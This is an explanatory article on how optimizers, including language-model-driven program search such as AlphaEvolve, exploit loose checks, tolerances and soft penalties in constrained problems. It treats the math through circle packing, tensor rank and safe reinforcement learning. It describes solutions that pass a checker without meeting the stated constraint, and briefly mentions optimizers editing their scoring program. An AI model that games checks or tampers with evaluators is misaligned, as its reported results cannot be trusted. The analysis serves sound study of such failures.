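# How optimizers exploit slack, relaxations and numerical tolerance in constraints

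## Constraints as stated and constraints as checked

Constrained optimization is the search for the best solution that meets a condition. A delivery firm looks for the cheapest set of routes that still reaches every customer, and an engineer looks for the lightest bridge that will carry a given load. The objective is the quantity that the search raises or lowers, and the constraint is the condition. The optimizer is whatever does the searching, such as a numerical solver, an evolutionary algorithm that mutates candidates and keeps the best, a neural network in training, or a language model revising its own code.

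An optimizer usually works with a stand-in for the constraint, which may be a penalty on the score, an easier version of the problem, a comparison that ignores errors in the seventh decimal place, or a test at a few hundred points. Any of these can let through solutions that break the constraint as stated. Constraints mostly exist to rule out solutions that would otherwise score well, so breaking one often improves the score, and a search that keeps the best-scoring solutions tends to end up with ones that break it.

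### Feasible and accepted

In symbols, the problem is

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

where x is a candidate solution, f is the objective, and g is positive exactly when x breaks the constraint. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write it as a minimization with any number of inequalities and equalities, but the difference is cosmetic. Maximizing f is the same as minimizing −f, several inequalities become one if g is the largest of them, and the equality h(x) = 0 is the inequality |h(x)| ≤ 0. A solution that satisfies the constraint exactly is feasible, and all such solutions together form the feasible set.

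In a simple circle-packing problem, two circles must fit inside a square of side 1 without overlapping, and the aim is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Versions with more circles are a popular test for AI-driven mathematical search. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) requires every center to lie at least one radius from each side, and the distance between any two centers to be at least the sum of the two radii. With two circles, the centers are farthest apart when the circles sit in opposite corners. The distance between them is then √2 × (1 − s), where s is the sum of the radii. This distance must be at least s, so s ≤ 2 − √2, or about 0.5858. Two circles of radius 0.2929 that touch in the middle of the square reach this limit. Because they touch, the non-overlap constraint has no slack, and such a constraint is called active. Small errors in checking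 matter most for active constraints, since any loosening lets the circles grow.

Now suppose the program that checks packings ignores overlaps of up to 0.01. Two circles of radius 0.2949 get through, with a sum of 0.5898 and an overlap just under the limit. They belong to the accepted set, meaning all solutions that the implemented check lets through or, where no yes-or-no check exists, that the training signal treats as good enough. They do not belong to the feasible set. Nominal satisfaction is that combination: membership of the accepted set without membership of the feasible set. (A check can also err the other way and throw out valid solutions. That costs performance, but it produces no nominal satisfaction.)

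### Where the gap comes from

A soft penalty allows violations but subtracts some rate times their size from f(x), and the optimizer maximizes the result. In the circle problem, at a rate of 0.3 per unit of overlap, the best solution is two circles of radius 0.5, one exactly on top of the other. Their radii sum to 1 and their overlap is also 1, so the net score is 0.7, compared with 0.5858 for the best valid packing. At a rate of 1, the valid packing wins again. The optimizer works correctly at both rates, but 0.3 is too low to prevent overlap.

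A relaxation replaces a problem with an easier one that has a larger allowed set. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the usual example, in which a variable that must be 0 or 1 is allowed to take any value in between. For the circles, one could drop the geometry and require only that their areas add up to no more than the area of the square. Every valid packing meets this relaxed rule, so the largest sum of radii it allows, about 0.798, is a correct upper limit on the true answer. Mathematicians use relaxations to find such limits. It is a mistake to treat the relaxed solution as a packing, because two circles of radius 0.399 cannot fit in that square without a large overlap.

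Solvers allow small constraint violations because computers round numbers, and a program that required constraints to hold exactly would reject good solutions over errors in the sixteenth digit. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a documentation page for the commercial solver Gurobi, gives default tolerances of 0.000001 for ordinary constraints and 0.00001 for deciding whether a variable is a whole number. It warns that these create a "gray zone" of slightly infeasible solutions that can still be accepted, though the solver does not explicitly search for them. An evolutionary search that keeps the highest-scoring solution can end up in this zone without anyone intending it.

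Granularity is the spacing or level at which a constraint is checked: points, time steps, test inputs, groups, averages. Many constraints cover infinitely many cases (a function must be positive everywhere, a robot must keep its distance at every instant), and a program can test only some of them. Suppose the overlap check uses a grid of 100 points, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 in each direction, and rejects a packing only if some point lies inside both circles. Circles of radius 0.296 in opposite corners overlap in a lens about 0.13 long and 0.015 wide. The lens falls between the grid points, so the packing passes with a sum of radii of 0.592. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of this sort among the loopholes found in work with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs and the best-scoring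 versions are kept.

The word "slack" has two nearly opposite meanings. Loosely, it means how far an implementation lets a solution violate a constraint. In textbooks, a slack variable measures the unused distance to the limit. Boyd and Vandenberghe, for example, turn an inequality such as aᵀx ≤ b into an equation, aᵀx + s = b, by adding a nonnegative variable s. If two circles must not overlap, a gap between them is slack in the textbook sense and doesn't violate the constraint.

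### Neighboring problems and hard cases

Sometimes the stated constraint is itself wrong. If the circles stand for cups on a tray, and nobody wrote down that fingers need room between them, a packing of touching cups is feasible but useless, and no improvement to the check will help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) groups omitted requirements and wrongly assessed ones as "proxy error", which makes sense for a study of why scores mislead, but separating them helps in deciding what to repair. Better tests would catch code that violates a written requirement the test suite never tried, but if nobody wrote the requirement down, the specification needs to be improved. This distinction disappears when the tests are the only specification, because nothing else defines the feasible set.

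A constraint can also be stated correctly but coded incorrectly. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, point out such an error in AlphaEvolve's evaluator for one inequality. The mathematics called for the largest absolute value of a function, but the code took the absolute value of the function's largest value. It therefore missed large negative values, and AlphaEvolve's reported bound of 1.4557 does not hold under the corrected formula. Minimizing the largest absolute value can be written as a constraint that the function stay between −t and t, with t as small as possible, and the code enforced only the upper limit. This fits the definition of nominal satisfaction, though the cause was a typo.

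Tampering differs from nominal satisfaction because the optimizer edits the scoring program, which changes which solutions pass. The remedy is access control, which is why Wang and colleagues keep their evaluator in a file that the evolved programs cannot modify. In nominal satisfaction, the scoring program runs as its author wrote it, so locking the file offers no protection. Wang and colleagues' evaluator, for example, accepts circles that overlap by up to a millionth.

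Harmless rounding error is harder to separate because the definition includes it, so a packing with an overlap of 0.000000000001 is strictly infeasible. The cases can be distinguished by moving the solution to a nearby feasible point and checking how much of the objective remains. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) evolved programs to pack 26 circles and scored them with a checker that allowed errors of 0.000001. Their best packing was not quite valid. Shrinking every radius by 0.00000001 made it exactly valid and reduced the sum of the radii from 2.635983099 to 2.635982839. AlphaEvolve's earlier record was 2.63586276, so almost all of the improvement remains after the repair.

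In an example from Gurobi, a model charges a fixed cost for building a facility, records the decision in a variable y that should be 0 or 1, and caps production at 1,000,000 × y. The solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as a whole number, which permits production of 9.999 units at a facility that hasn't been built. All of that production depends on the tiny violation of the whole-number rule, because setting y to exactly 0 would cap production at 0.

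The checker's tolerance for the 26 circles was deliberate, so whether the packing counts as nominal satisfaction at all depends on the stated constraint. The packing breaks a rule of "no overlap", though harmlessly, but it is feasible if the rule was "no overlap beyond 0.000001". Wang and colleagues handle this well by giving the tolerant and strict versions separate names, treating them as two different problems, and shrinking the radii to carry a result from one to the other.

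The designer's intention determines whether using the tolerance is cheating, but not which problem a reported sum is a solution to. Shrinking all 26 radii by the full tolerance of 0.000001 makes the solution valid and lowers the sum by 0.000026, so the tolerance can raise the sum by at most that much. The best sums that Wang and colleagues list for ThetaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve differ by only about 0.00000025, a hundredth of that amount. Ranking the two therefore requires the same check for both, but the published descriptions disagree about ShinkaEvolve's tolerance, which Lange and colleagues give as 0.000001 and Wang and colleagues as 0.0000001.

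### Constraints on behavior

In reinforcement learning, x is a rule of behavior rather than a single object such as a packing. The system repeatedly observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The rule, called the policy and written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes it to increase the expected total reward. When the system is a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a little more text.

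Unlike a game, an essay has no score to use as the reward, so developers train a second model on human judgments and use its output instead. Wahi describes this reward model as a compression of human preferences, which depend on context and trade-offs, into a single number.

A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an output meets a requirement. Proof checkers, test suites and the circle checker are all verifiers. In ThetaEvolve, a packing that passes the validity check scores the sum of its radii, and one that fails scores −0.1 whatever its radii. An overlap big enough to fail the check therefore never raises the score, though it could under the penalty of 0.3 per unit.

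Scoring errors do harm when they favor some outputs over others and the search can reach the favored ones. Wahi gives the example of a harmless error, in which a scorer adds the same constant to every output's score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so optimizing against the scorer does no damage.

The standard way to put a constraint on a policy is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) traces to Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Every step produces a reward and also a cost, for instance a cost of 1 whenever a robot comes too close to a person. The problem is then

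maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected total reward under the policy, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. Later steps usually count for less: the reward and cost at step t carry a weight of γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. A policy is feasible if its expected cost stays within the budget. Setting g(π) = C(π) − d brings back the form of the circle problem. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses the same form for agents that work under a spending limit, with g as the probability of overspending minus the probability that the designer will put up with.

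Expected cost is an average, so a feasible policy may still come too close to people occasionally. That is fine if the designer meant to set a budget, but if the rule was "never", the budget loosens it, and some of the policies that meet the budget satisfy the rule only nominally. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) separates a limit on violations averaged over all scenarios, a limit within each scenario, and a requirement on every single decision. If its 5 percent limit applied only to the overall average, a policy could violate the constraint half the time in a difficult scenario that makes up a tenth of all cases, as long as it committed no violations in the rest. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tightens the average differently, by bounding the expected future cost after every history that the policy can reach, whereas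 the standard form bounds it only from the start.

A stated constraint can also differ from the checked one when the budget and the cost are on different scales. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the two must be on the same scale, yet many safety tasks state the budget as an undiscounted sum over an episode. Suppose the stated rule allows 25 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps, and a careless implementation compares that 25 with the discounted cost at γ = 0.99. A policy that violates on one step in four has a discounted cost just under 25, so it passes despite about 250 violations per episode.

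## How much a small violation can gain an optimizer

If only a constraint prevents a small step from improving an optimizer's best solution, that solution lies at the edge of what the constraint check accepts. In *solar* (2024), a set of test problems built on a simulator of a solar thermal power plant, the best designs from preliminary runs often lay at or close to their limits. When the check allows a tolerance, the edge lies beyond the stated limit by that tolerance. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) observe in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* that nonlinear solvers tend to use up their feasibility tolerance when doing so improves the objective.

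### The price of a constraint

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions describe the best solution of a constrained problem using a number for each constraint, called its multiplier and usually written λ. The best solution satisfies every constraint, and no multiplier is negative. A constraint with unused room has a multiplier of zero, a rule called complementary slackness. The pull of the objective exactly balances the push of the active constraints (those with no unused room), each weighted by its multiplier. For a ball resting against a wall on a slope, the multiplier is the force of the wall on the ball, which is zero if the two don't touch.

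Economists call the multiplier a shadow price. If a firm's warehouse is full, the multiplier on floor space is the extra profit from one more square meter. The multiplier is zero if the warehouse is half empty, because more space would add no profit.

This price limits what an optimizer can gain from a loosened constraint. A problem is convex, in the maximizing form used here, when f is straight or bends downward and g is straight or bends upward, which rules out separate peaks. For most convex problems there is a finite λ high enough that charging λ per unit of g removes every reason to violate the constraint:

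f(x) − λg(x) ≤ f* for every x

where f* is the best feasible score. This property is strong duality, with a multiplier that actually exists. Now let a checker accept anything with g(x) ≤ e. Any accepted x then has f(x) ≤ f* + λg(x) ≤ f* + λe, so loosening the constraint by e gains at most λe. Boyd and Vandenberghe state the same bound for minimization, with one such term for each constraint. For the two circles in a square, λ is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, so an allowed overlap of 0.01 adds about 0.004 to the sum of the radii. (The penalty of 0.3 per unit of overlap failed because it was below this price.)

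The same inequality shows that if some solution clears the limit by a margin m and scores D less than the best one, then λ ≤ D/m. For example, if a design stays 0.1 inside its limit and scores 5 points less than the best one, λ is at most 50, and a tolerance of 0.000001 can gain at most 0.00005 points. Slater's condition, the usual test for whether a convex problem has a finite multiplier, requires that a solution with some margin exists.

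### Can a tiny tolerance do only tiny harm?

Under these conditions, a tiny tolerance does little harm as long as the multiplier is moderate. In the simplest case, maximizing x subject to x ≤ 1, the multiplier is 1 and loosening the limit by e gains exactly e.

Even here, what counts as "tiny" depends on the units. If a programmer rewrites the limit x ≤ 1 as 0.001x ≤ 0.001 and keeps a tolerance of 0.000001, the check accepts x = 1.001, and the gain is a thousand times larger. Gurobi's example of the unbuilt facility works the same way, because each unit of violation in the yes-or-no variable allows a million units of production.

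If the problem is to maximize x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only feasible value is 0, but a tolerance of 0.000001 lets x reach 0.001. Limiting x to 0.000001 would require a tolerance of 0.000000000001. The problem is convex, but the bound doesn't apply because no x makes x² less than 0 and no finite multiplier exists. For any positive λ, x − λx² is positive when x is between 0 and 1/λ. Constraints like this arise whenever a program checks an equation by squaring the error, as mean squared error does. Higher powers let x grow further. With x¹⁰ ≤ 0 and the same tolerance, x can reach 0.25.

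In both of these cases, the gain goes to zero as the tolerance does. This does not hold for every problem, and the standard counterexample comes from tensors.

### A gain that no tolerance removes

Here, a tensor is a table of numbers with three indices. The simplest kind, called rank-one, is built from three vectors u, v and w. It is written u⊗v⊗w, and its entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. The task is to find as few rank-one tensors as possible, subject to the constraint that their sum equals a given tensor.

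Take two vectors a and b that point in different directions, and let

T = a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a

Write a³ for a⊗a⊗a. Expanding the tensor cube of a + eb, while keeping the order of the factors, gives

(a + eb)³ = a³ + eT + e²(a⊗b⊗b + b⊗a⊗b + b⊗b⊗a) + e³b³

Subtracting a³ and dividing by e leaves

((a + eb)³ − a³)/e = T + e(a⊗b⊗b + b⊗a⊗b + b⊗b⊗a) + e²b³

The left side has only two rank-one terms, and the right side approaches T as e shrinks. In *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, de Silva and Lim credit Landsberg with the insight that T is the derivative of (a + tb)³ at t = 0 and the two-term expression is the corresponding difference quotient.

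With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), T has eight entries, three of them 1 and the rest 0. The two-term sum matches the three 1s exactly and is off by at most e in the other entries. If e is 0.000001, a checker that allows an error of 0.000001 in each entry therefore accepts the two-term sum.

Two rank-one terms cannot sum to T exactly. Split T by its first index into two 2×2 layers. The first has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Adding p times the first layer to q times the second gives a matrix with determinant −p². Suppose T were u⊗v⊗w plus another rank-one term. Choose p and q, not both zero, so that pu₁ + qu₂ = 0. The first term then drops out of the combined matrix, which therefore has rank at most one and determinant 0. So p = 0, and since q is then nonzero, u₂ = 0. By the same argument, the second entry of the other term's first vector is also 0. The second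 layer of T would then be all zeros, but it contains a 1.

The best score is thus 3 terms with an exact check and 2 terms with any nonzero tolerance. The disadvantage of using 2 terms is that they nearly cancel, and their coefficients, 1/e and −1/e, grow in magnitude as e shrinks.

| Tolerance | Gain under x ≤ 1 | Gain under x² ≤ 0 | Terms saved in writing T | Size of coefficients in this formula |
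|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

De Silva and Lim prove that whenever sums of r terms, with vectors scaled to length 1, converge to a tensor of rank greater than r, at least two of the coefficients grow without limit. If all the coefficients stayed bounded, every coefficient and vector would converge along some subsequence, and the limit would be an exact sum of r terms.

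A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The tensors of rank at most 2 do not form a closed set, since T is a limit of them and has rank 3. However small a positive tolerance is, it admits such limits as well as the set itself. A tensor's border rank is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it to any desired accuracy, and T has border rank 2. T therefore has no best two-term approximation, and de Silva and Lim show that the tensors of its size with this property fill a region of positive volume, so a random tensor of that size has some chance of being one.

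Capping the coefficients removes the jump. If they may not exceed 1,000, every two-term sum stays at least some fixed distance from T, and any tolerance below that distance makes the answer 3 again. More generally, if f and g are continuous and the search stays inside a closed, bounded region, the gain from a tolerance goes to zero as the tolerance does, though sometimes slowly, as with x¹⁰.

### Telling a real solution from a limit

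The same question is open in the search for fast matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 3×3 matrices in the ordinary way takes 27 multiplications of entries. Each multiplication corresponds to one rank-one term of a particular tensor, and the best known exact formula has 23 terms. Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, trained networks to find such formulas and tracked the total size of the terms along with the error. With 23 terms, the error fell to 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, at a total size of about 76. With 22 terms, the error fell only as fast as the terms grew, and reached 0.0000045 at a total size of about 630,000. A checker with a tolerance of 0.00001 that ignored the size of the terms would have accepted this result as a record. The growing terms suggest that 22 terms can approximate the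 product ever more closely but not compute it exactly. Andreini and colleagues rightly don't claim that no 22-term formula exists, since their search may have missed one.

Large canceling terms also reduce numerical accuracy. When a program with 16 digits of precision subtracts the two terms of size 1/e, it adds a rounding error of roughly 10⁻¹⁶/e to the approximation error of about e. The two errors are equal at e = 10⁻⁸, so the two-term formula for T gives about eight correct digits at best on arbitrary inputs. Such a problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the input produce large errors in the output.

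A convex problem can still be ill-conditioned. A semidefinite program is a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. *Perturbation Analysis of Singular Semidefinite Programs and Its Applications to Control Problems* (2016) gives an example whose minimum moves from −√5 (about −2.24) to −√2 (about −1.41) when its coefficients change by 10⁻¹⁶. Solvers themselves introduce larger changes. According to *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018), they treat each equation as satisfied within a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸, so they in effect solve a neighboring problem. The usual signs of success don't reveal the difference. *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment--SOS Hierarchies* (2026) found sequences of computed bounds that looked smooth and convergent but followed the wrong rate.

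Approximate formulas are still useful. *New results in canonical polyadic decomposition over finite fields* (2025) calls them essential for most progress on fast matrix multiplication, because mathematicians know how to turn them into exact ones and how much extra work that takes. The conversion combines the approximations at several values of e so that the errors cancel. For T, half the difference between (a + b)³ and (a − b)³ is T + b³, so subtracting b³ gives T exactly. This adds one term and reduces the coefficients from a million to at most 1. For large matrices, the extra terms hardly matter. A proof in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026) repeats an approximate r-term formula through k levels of blocks and gets an exact one with at most (kD + 1)rᵏ terms, where D is fixed. The factor kD + 1 grows so much more slowly than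 rᵏ that it doesn't affect the exponent in the running time.

### Random error and selected error

Besides fixed features such as a tolerance or a squared error, many checks have noise because they use a sample of test cases or a simulation with random inputs. Even if this noise averages to zero over all candidates, it is biased among those the optimizer selects, because the optimizer tends to pick candidates that the noise made look better.

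Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give an example with three options that are all worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each with a random error of standard deviation 1 and picks the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is too high by 0.85 on average. This average error grows to 1.5 standard deviations with 10 equally good options, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million.

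These figures assume that the candidates are equally good. Real differences between them reduce the error, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the article, give an expected error of 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, where the original had 0.22. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) has a general formula for the best of N candidates, for the case where both quality and noise follow normal distributions. If λ now stands for the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and V for the variance of the noise, the expected error of the winner is

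√(V(1 − λ)) × m

where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 3.24 for 1,000. When quality and noise vary equally, λ is one half and the error is 2.3 noise standard deviations. The winner is also better than average by 2.3, so half of its apparent lead is real.

For constraints, the harm comes from candidates that pass by luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates each violate a limit by three standard deviations of the measurement noise. Each has a 0.00135 chance of measuring as acceptable, so the chance that at least one passes is 74 percent. This can happen with a pass threshold alone, even if the optimizer doesn't select the highest score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language models that propose changes to an AI system and keep those that measure as improvements. It considers a change whose harm equals one standard deviation of the noise.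 If such a change passes, its measured effect is too favorable by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so it looks like a modest improvement.

Scoring the winner again on separate data removes this bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared systems that each tried between 3 and 50 variants and reported the best score. When the systems used the same test data to pick the best variant and report its score, the inflation grew with the number of variants, so the comparison was "partly measuring who searched harder." When they used separate data for the reported score, the bias stayed within 0.4 percentage points.

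Fresh data does not help against a fixed fault in the check. A packing that overlaps by less than the tolerance will pass the same checker every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the whole predicted benefit of the chosen treatment is illusory, even though the model predicts past outcomes accurately, the past data come from random assignment, and separate samples are used to choose the treatment and evaluate it. The model is wrong mainly in regions with few past cases, and optimization leads to those regions. Exposing such an error requires a different check, such as a stricter tolerance or a measurement of the real outcome.

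### Four premises of exploitation

An optimizer exploits a loose constraint only if the constraint accepts infeasible solutions that score better than the feasible ones, and the search can reach those solutions and is strong enough to find them.

A program can check a formula with whole-number coefficients without any tolerance by multiplying it out in exact arithmetic and comparing the result with the target entry by entry. This check would reject every two-term formula for T.

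Sometimes the gap exists but lies outside the space that the optimizer searches. AlphaTensor, a reinforcement-learning system for finding matrix multiplication formulas, picks its coefficients from a finite set, so it cannot represent terms that grow like 1/e. An optimizer can also miss the gap because the approximate solutions are hard to find. Twenty terms are known to be enough to approximate the 3×3 multiplication tensor to any accuracy, yet when Andreini and colleagues ran their search seven times each with 20 and 21 terms, the error on held-out examples never fell below 0.001. This difficulty is weak protection, because a better search method may overcome it.

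A reachable violation may also gain nothing. In a convex problem, a multiplier of zero guarantees that no amount of loosening improves the objective, because f(x) ≤ f* + λe. Without convexity, the guarantee fails. If the limit is x ≤ 1 and the objective has a low peak at 0.5 and a high one at 1.005, the best feasible solution can be the low peak, where the limit is not binding and its multiplier is zero. Loosening the limit by 0.001 then gains nothing, but loosening it by 0.005 makes the high peak feasible.

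How much searching it takes to find the gap depends on the method. If one candidate in 100,000 falls into the gap, a random search of 1,000 candidates finds it about 1 percent of the time, and a search of a million almost always does. A method that follows the slope of the objective needs much less searching, because the slope already points across the limit wherever the multiplier is positive. So if a weak optimizer hasn't exploited the gap, that is poor evidence that a stronger one won't. Removing the gap, or the gain from crossing it, works against both weak and strong optimizers.

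## Soft penalties: violations at a finite price

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduces a set of simulated robot tasks, uses the example of a self-driving car to illustrate the weakness of a soft penalty. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, training can produce a reckless driver, because the extra trips earn more than the collisions cost in fines. The designer rarely knows before training how high the fine must be to prevent this.

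### Quadratic and absolute-value penalties

Consider minimizing x² subject to x ≥ 1. The answer is x = 1, and the multiplier is 2, because lowering the limit by a small amount e reduces x² by about 2e. A quadratic penalty of weight r drops the constraint and charges for any x below 1:

minimize x² + (r/2)(1 − x)²

The derivative, 2x − r(1 − x), is zero at x = r/(2 + r), so x falls short of the limit by 2/(2 + r). At r = 100 the shortfall is about 0.02. A larger r shrinks the shortfall, but no finite r removes it, because a violation of size v lowers the objective by about 2v and adds a penalty of (r/2)v², which is smaller than 2v when v is small enough.

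An absolute-value penalty uses r(1 − x) instead. It grows at rate r even for the smallest violation, so once r exceeds 2 the best solution is exactly x = 1. Textbooks call such a penalty exact. The overlap penalty in the circle problem was of this type, with a threshold of 0.414.

| Weight r | Shortfall with quadratic penalty | Shortfall with absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
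| 10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0 |

The exact penalty's drawback is its kink at the limit. With r = 10 and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves a point just below 1 up by 0.08 and a point just above 1 down by 0.02, so x keeps jumping around the limit unless the steps shrink. The quadratic penalty is smooth, and a designer who knows the multiplier can offset its shortfall by adding a margin to the limit. In this example, setting the limit at 1.02 with r = 100 puts x at exactly 1.

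Quadratic penalties also appear in robot training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a task in which a two-legged robot must avoid stepping into hazard zones. The penalty grows with the square of the foot's depth in the zone. A foot one tenth of the way to the center incurs a hundredth of the penalty at the center, so the penalty for grazing the edge is very small.

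### Capped and one-off penalties

Suppose the penalty on x is r(1 − x), capped at 0.5. Then x = 0 has a total score of at most 0.5, while x = 1 has a score of 1. Lower scores are better, so ignoring the constraint gives a better score at every r. To prevent this, the cap would have to be at least 1, which is the whole gain from ignoring the constraint. A fixed penalty for any violation has the same weakness, because once the constraint is violated, violating it further adds no penalty and the constraint no longer affects the slope of the score.

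In the Safety Gym experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the cost is 1 on any time step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source. A robot already inside a hazard zone can therefore knock over a vase without increasing the cost for that step. The speed-limit task of Tomilin and colleagues by default assigns the same cost to slightly exceeding the limit as to doubling it, though they also provide a version in which the cost grows with the excess speed. Per-step costs add up over an episode, so a long violation has a higher total cost than a short one.

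### From a larger weight to a multiplier

A larger weight reduces the quadratic shortfall but makes the problem ill-conditioned. If we add a second variable and minimize x² + y² with the same penalty on x, then below the limit the score has curvature 2 + r in the x direction and only 2 in the y direction. Gradient descent must use steps small enough for the steep direction, so it progresses slowly along the shallow one. With a step size of 1/(2 + r), reducing y by 99 percent takes about 230 steps at r = 100 and 2.3 million at r = 1,000,000.

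Augmented Lagrangian methods, which Hestenes and Powell introduced in 1969, get around this by keeping r moderate and adding a separate price λ:

minimize x² + λ(1 − x) + (r/2)(1 − x)²

The method starts at λ = 0, solves for x, raises λ by r times the shortfall, and solves again. With r = 100, the first solution falls short by 0.0196, which raises λ to 1.96. The second falls short by 0.00038 and the third by 0.0000075. Each round divides the shortfall by 51 while λ approaches the true multiplier of 2. (For inequalities, the full method also keeps λ from going negative.)

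Safe reinforcement learning usually applies the simpler Lagrangian method, without the quadratic term. Ray and colleagues write it as

maximize over π, minimize over λ ≥ 0: R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

with reward R, cost C and budget d as before. In each round, the program runs the current policy and measures its reward and cost. It then changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost. Finally, it adds η(C − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 45 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.2. If the cost later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 per round.

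The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the penalty to reach that rate. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, points out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0.

### Why the price overshoots

The multiplier rises only after a violation has begun, and it keeps rising until the violation ends. For example, the problem of maximizing x subject to x ≤ 1 has a correct multiplier of 1. Suppose x changes at the rate 1 − λ and λ at the rate x − 1, starting from x = 1 and λ = 0. At first there is no penalty for violations, so x climbs, reaching 2 by the time λ reaches 1. Because x is still over the limit, λ keeps rising, and it is 2, twice its correct value, when x gets back to 1. x then falls to 0 by the time λ is back to 1. This cycle repeats forever, with x averaging exactly 1.

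*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same trade-off in robot training. The multiplier permits violations if it reacts too slowly and makes the policy overly cautious if it reacts too aggressively. The book compares the basic update to integral control, the part of a standard controller that accumulates past error. A 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel adds the other two parts, which respond to the current error and its trend. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and shows that the two earlier methods are special cases of it.

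The quadratic term of the augmented method also damps the cycle, because it penalizes a violation as soon as it appears. In the tests of *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), the augmented version had a steadier multiplier and reached the safety threshold much faster than the standard one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same term for a harder case, in which a neural network sets a separate multiplier for every state. Such a network can spread a large multiplier from a hazard to the safe area around it.

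Damping doesn't prevent violations when an agent learns a new ability. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe area. With a Lagrangian method, the robot roughly kept to the limit until about iteration 350, partly because it hadn't yet learned to run. Once it did, the multiplier needed to enforce the limit jumped, and violations spiked before the actual multiplier caught up.

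### Problems with no right price

A correct penalty coefficient is guaranteed to exist only for convex problems, and neural network training is not convex. Ramirez and colleagues show how the method can fail with a small example, minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.866. The penalized version drops the limit and minimizes cos x + c sin x, but no value of c puts the minimum at π/6. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, double the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0, well within the limit, but cos x is at its worst value, 1.

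At c = 1 the two ends tie. Alternating equally between them makes sin x and cos x both average 0.5, which meets the limit on sin x and beats the true answer of 0.866 for cos x. But half of the time, the constraint violation is as large as possible. A multiplier that swings around 1 produces this kind of alternation, so a training curve can meet the limit on average even when no single policy along the way does.

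Charging only for the excess over 0.5 works here if the weight is high enough. Jumping to π/2 gains 0.866 for an excess of 0.5, so the weight must be above 1.73. The multiplier at π/6 is only 0.58, a third of that, because it measures only the gain from a small step. Without convexity, then, a weight above the multiplier may not be enough, even for an exact penalty. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism. The plain Lagrangian method never settles on this problem, but with enough damping it found the right answer at every limit they tried.

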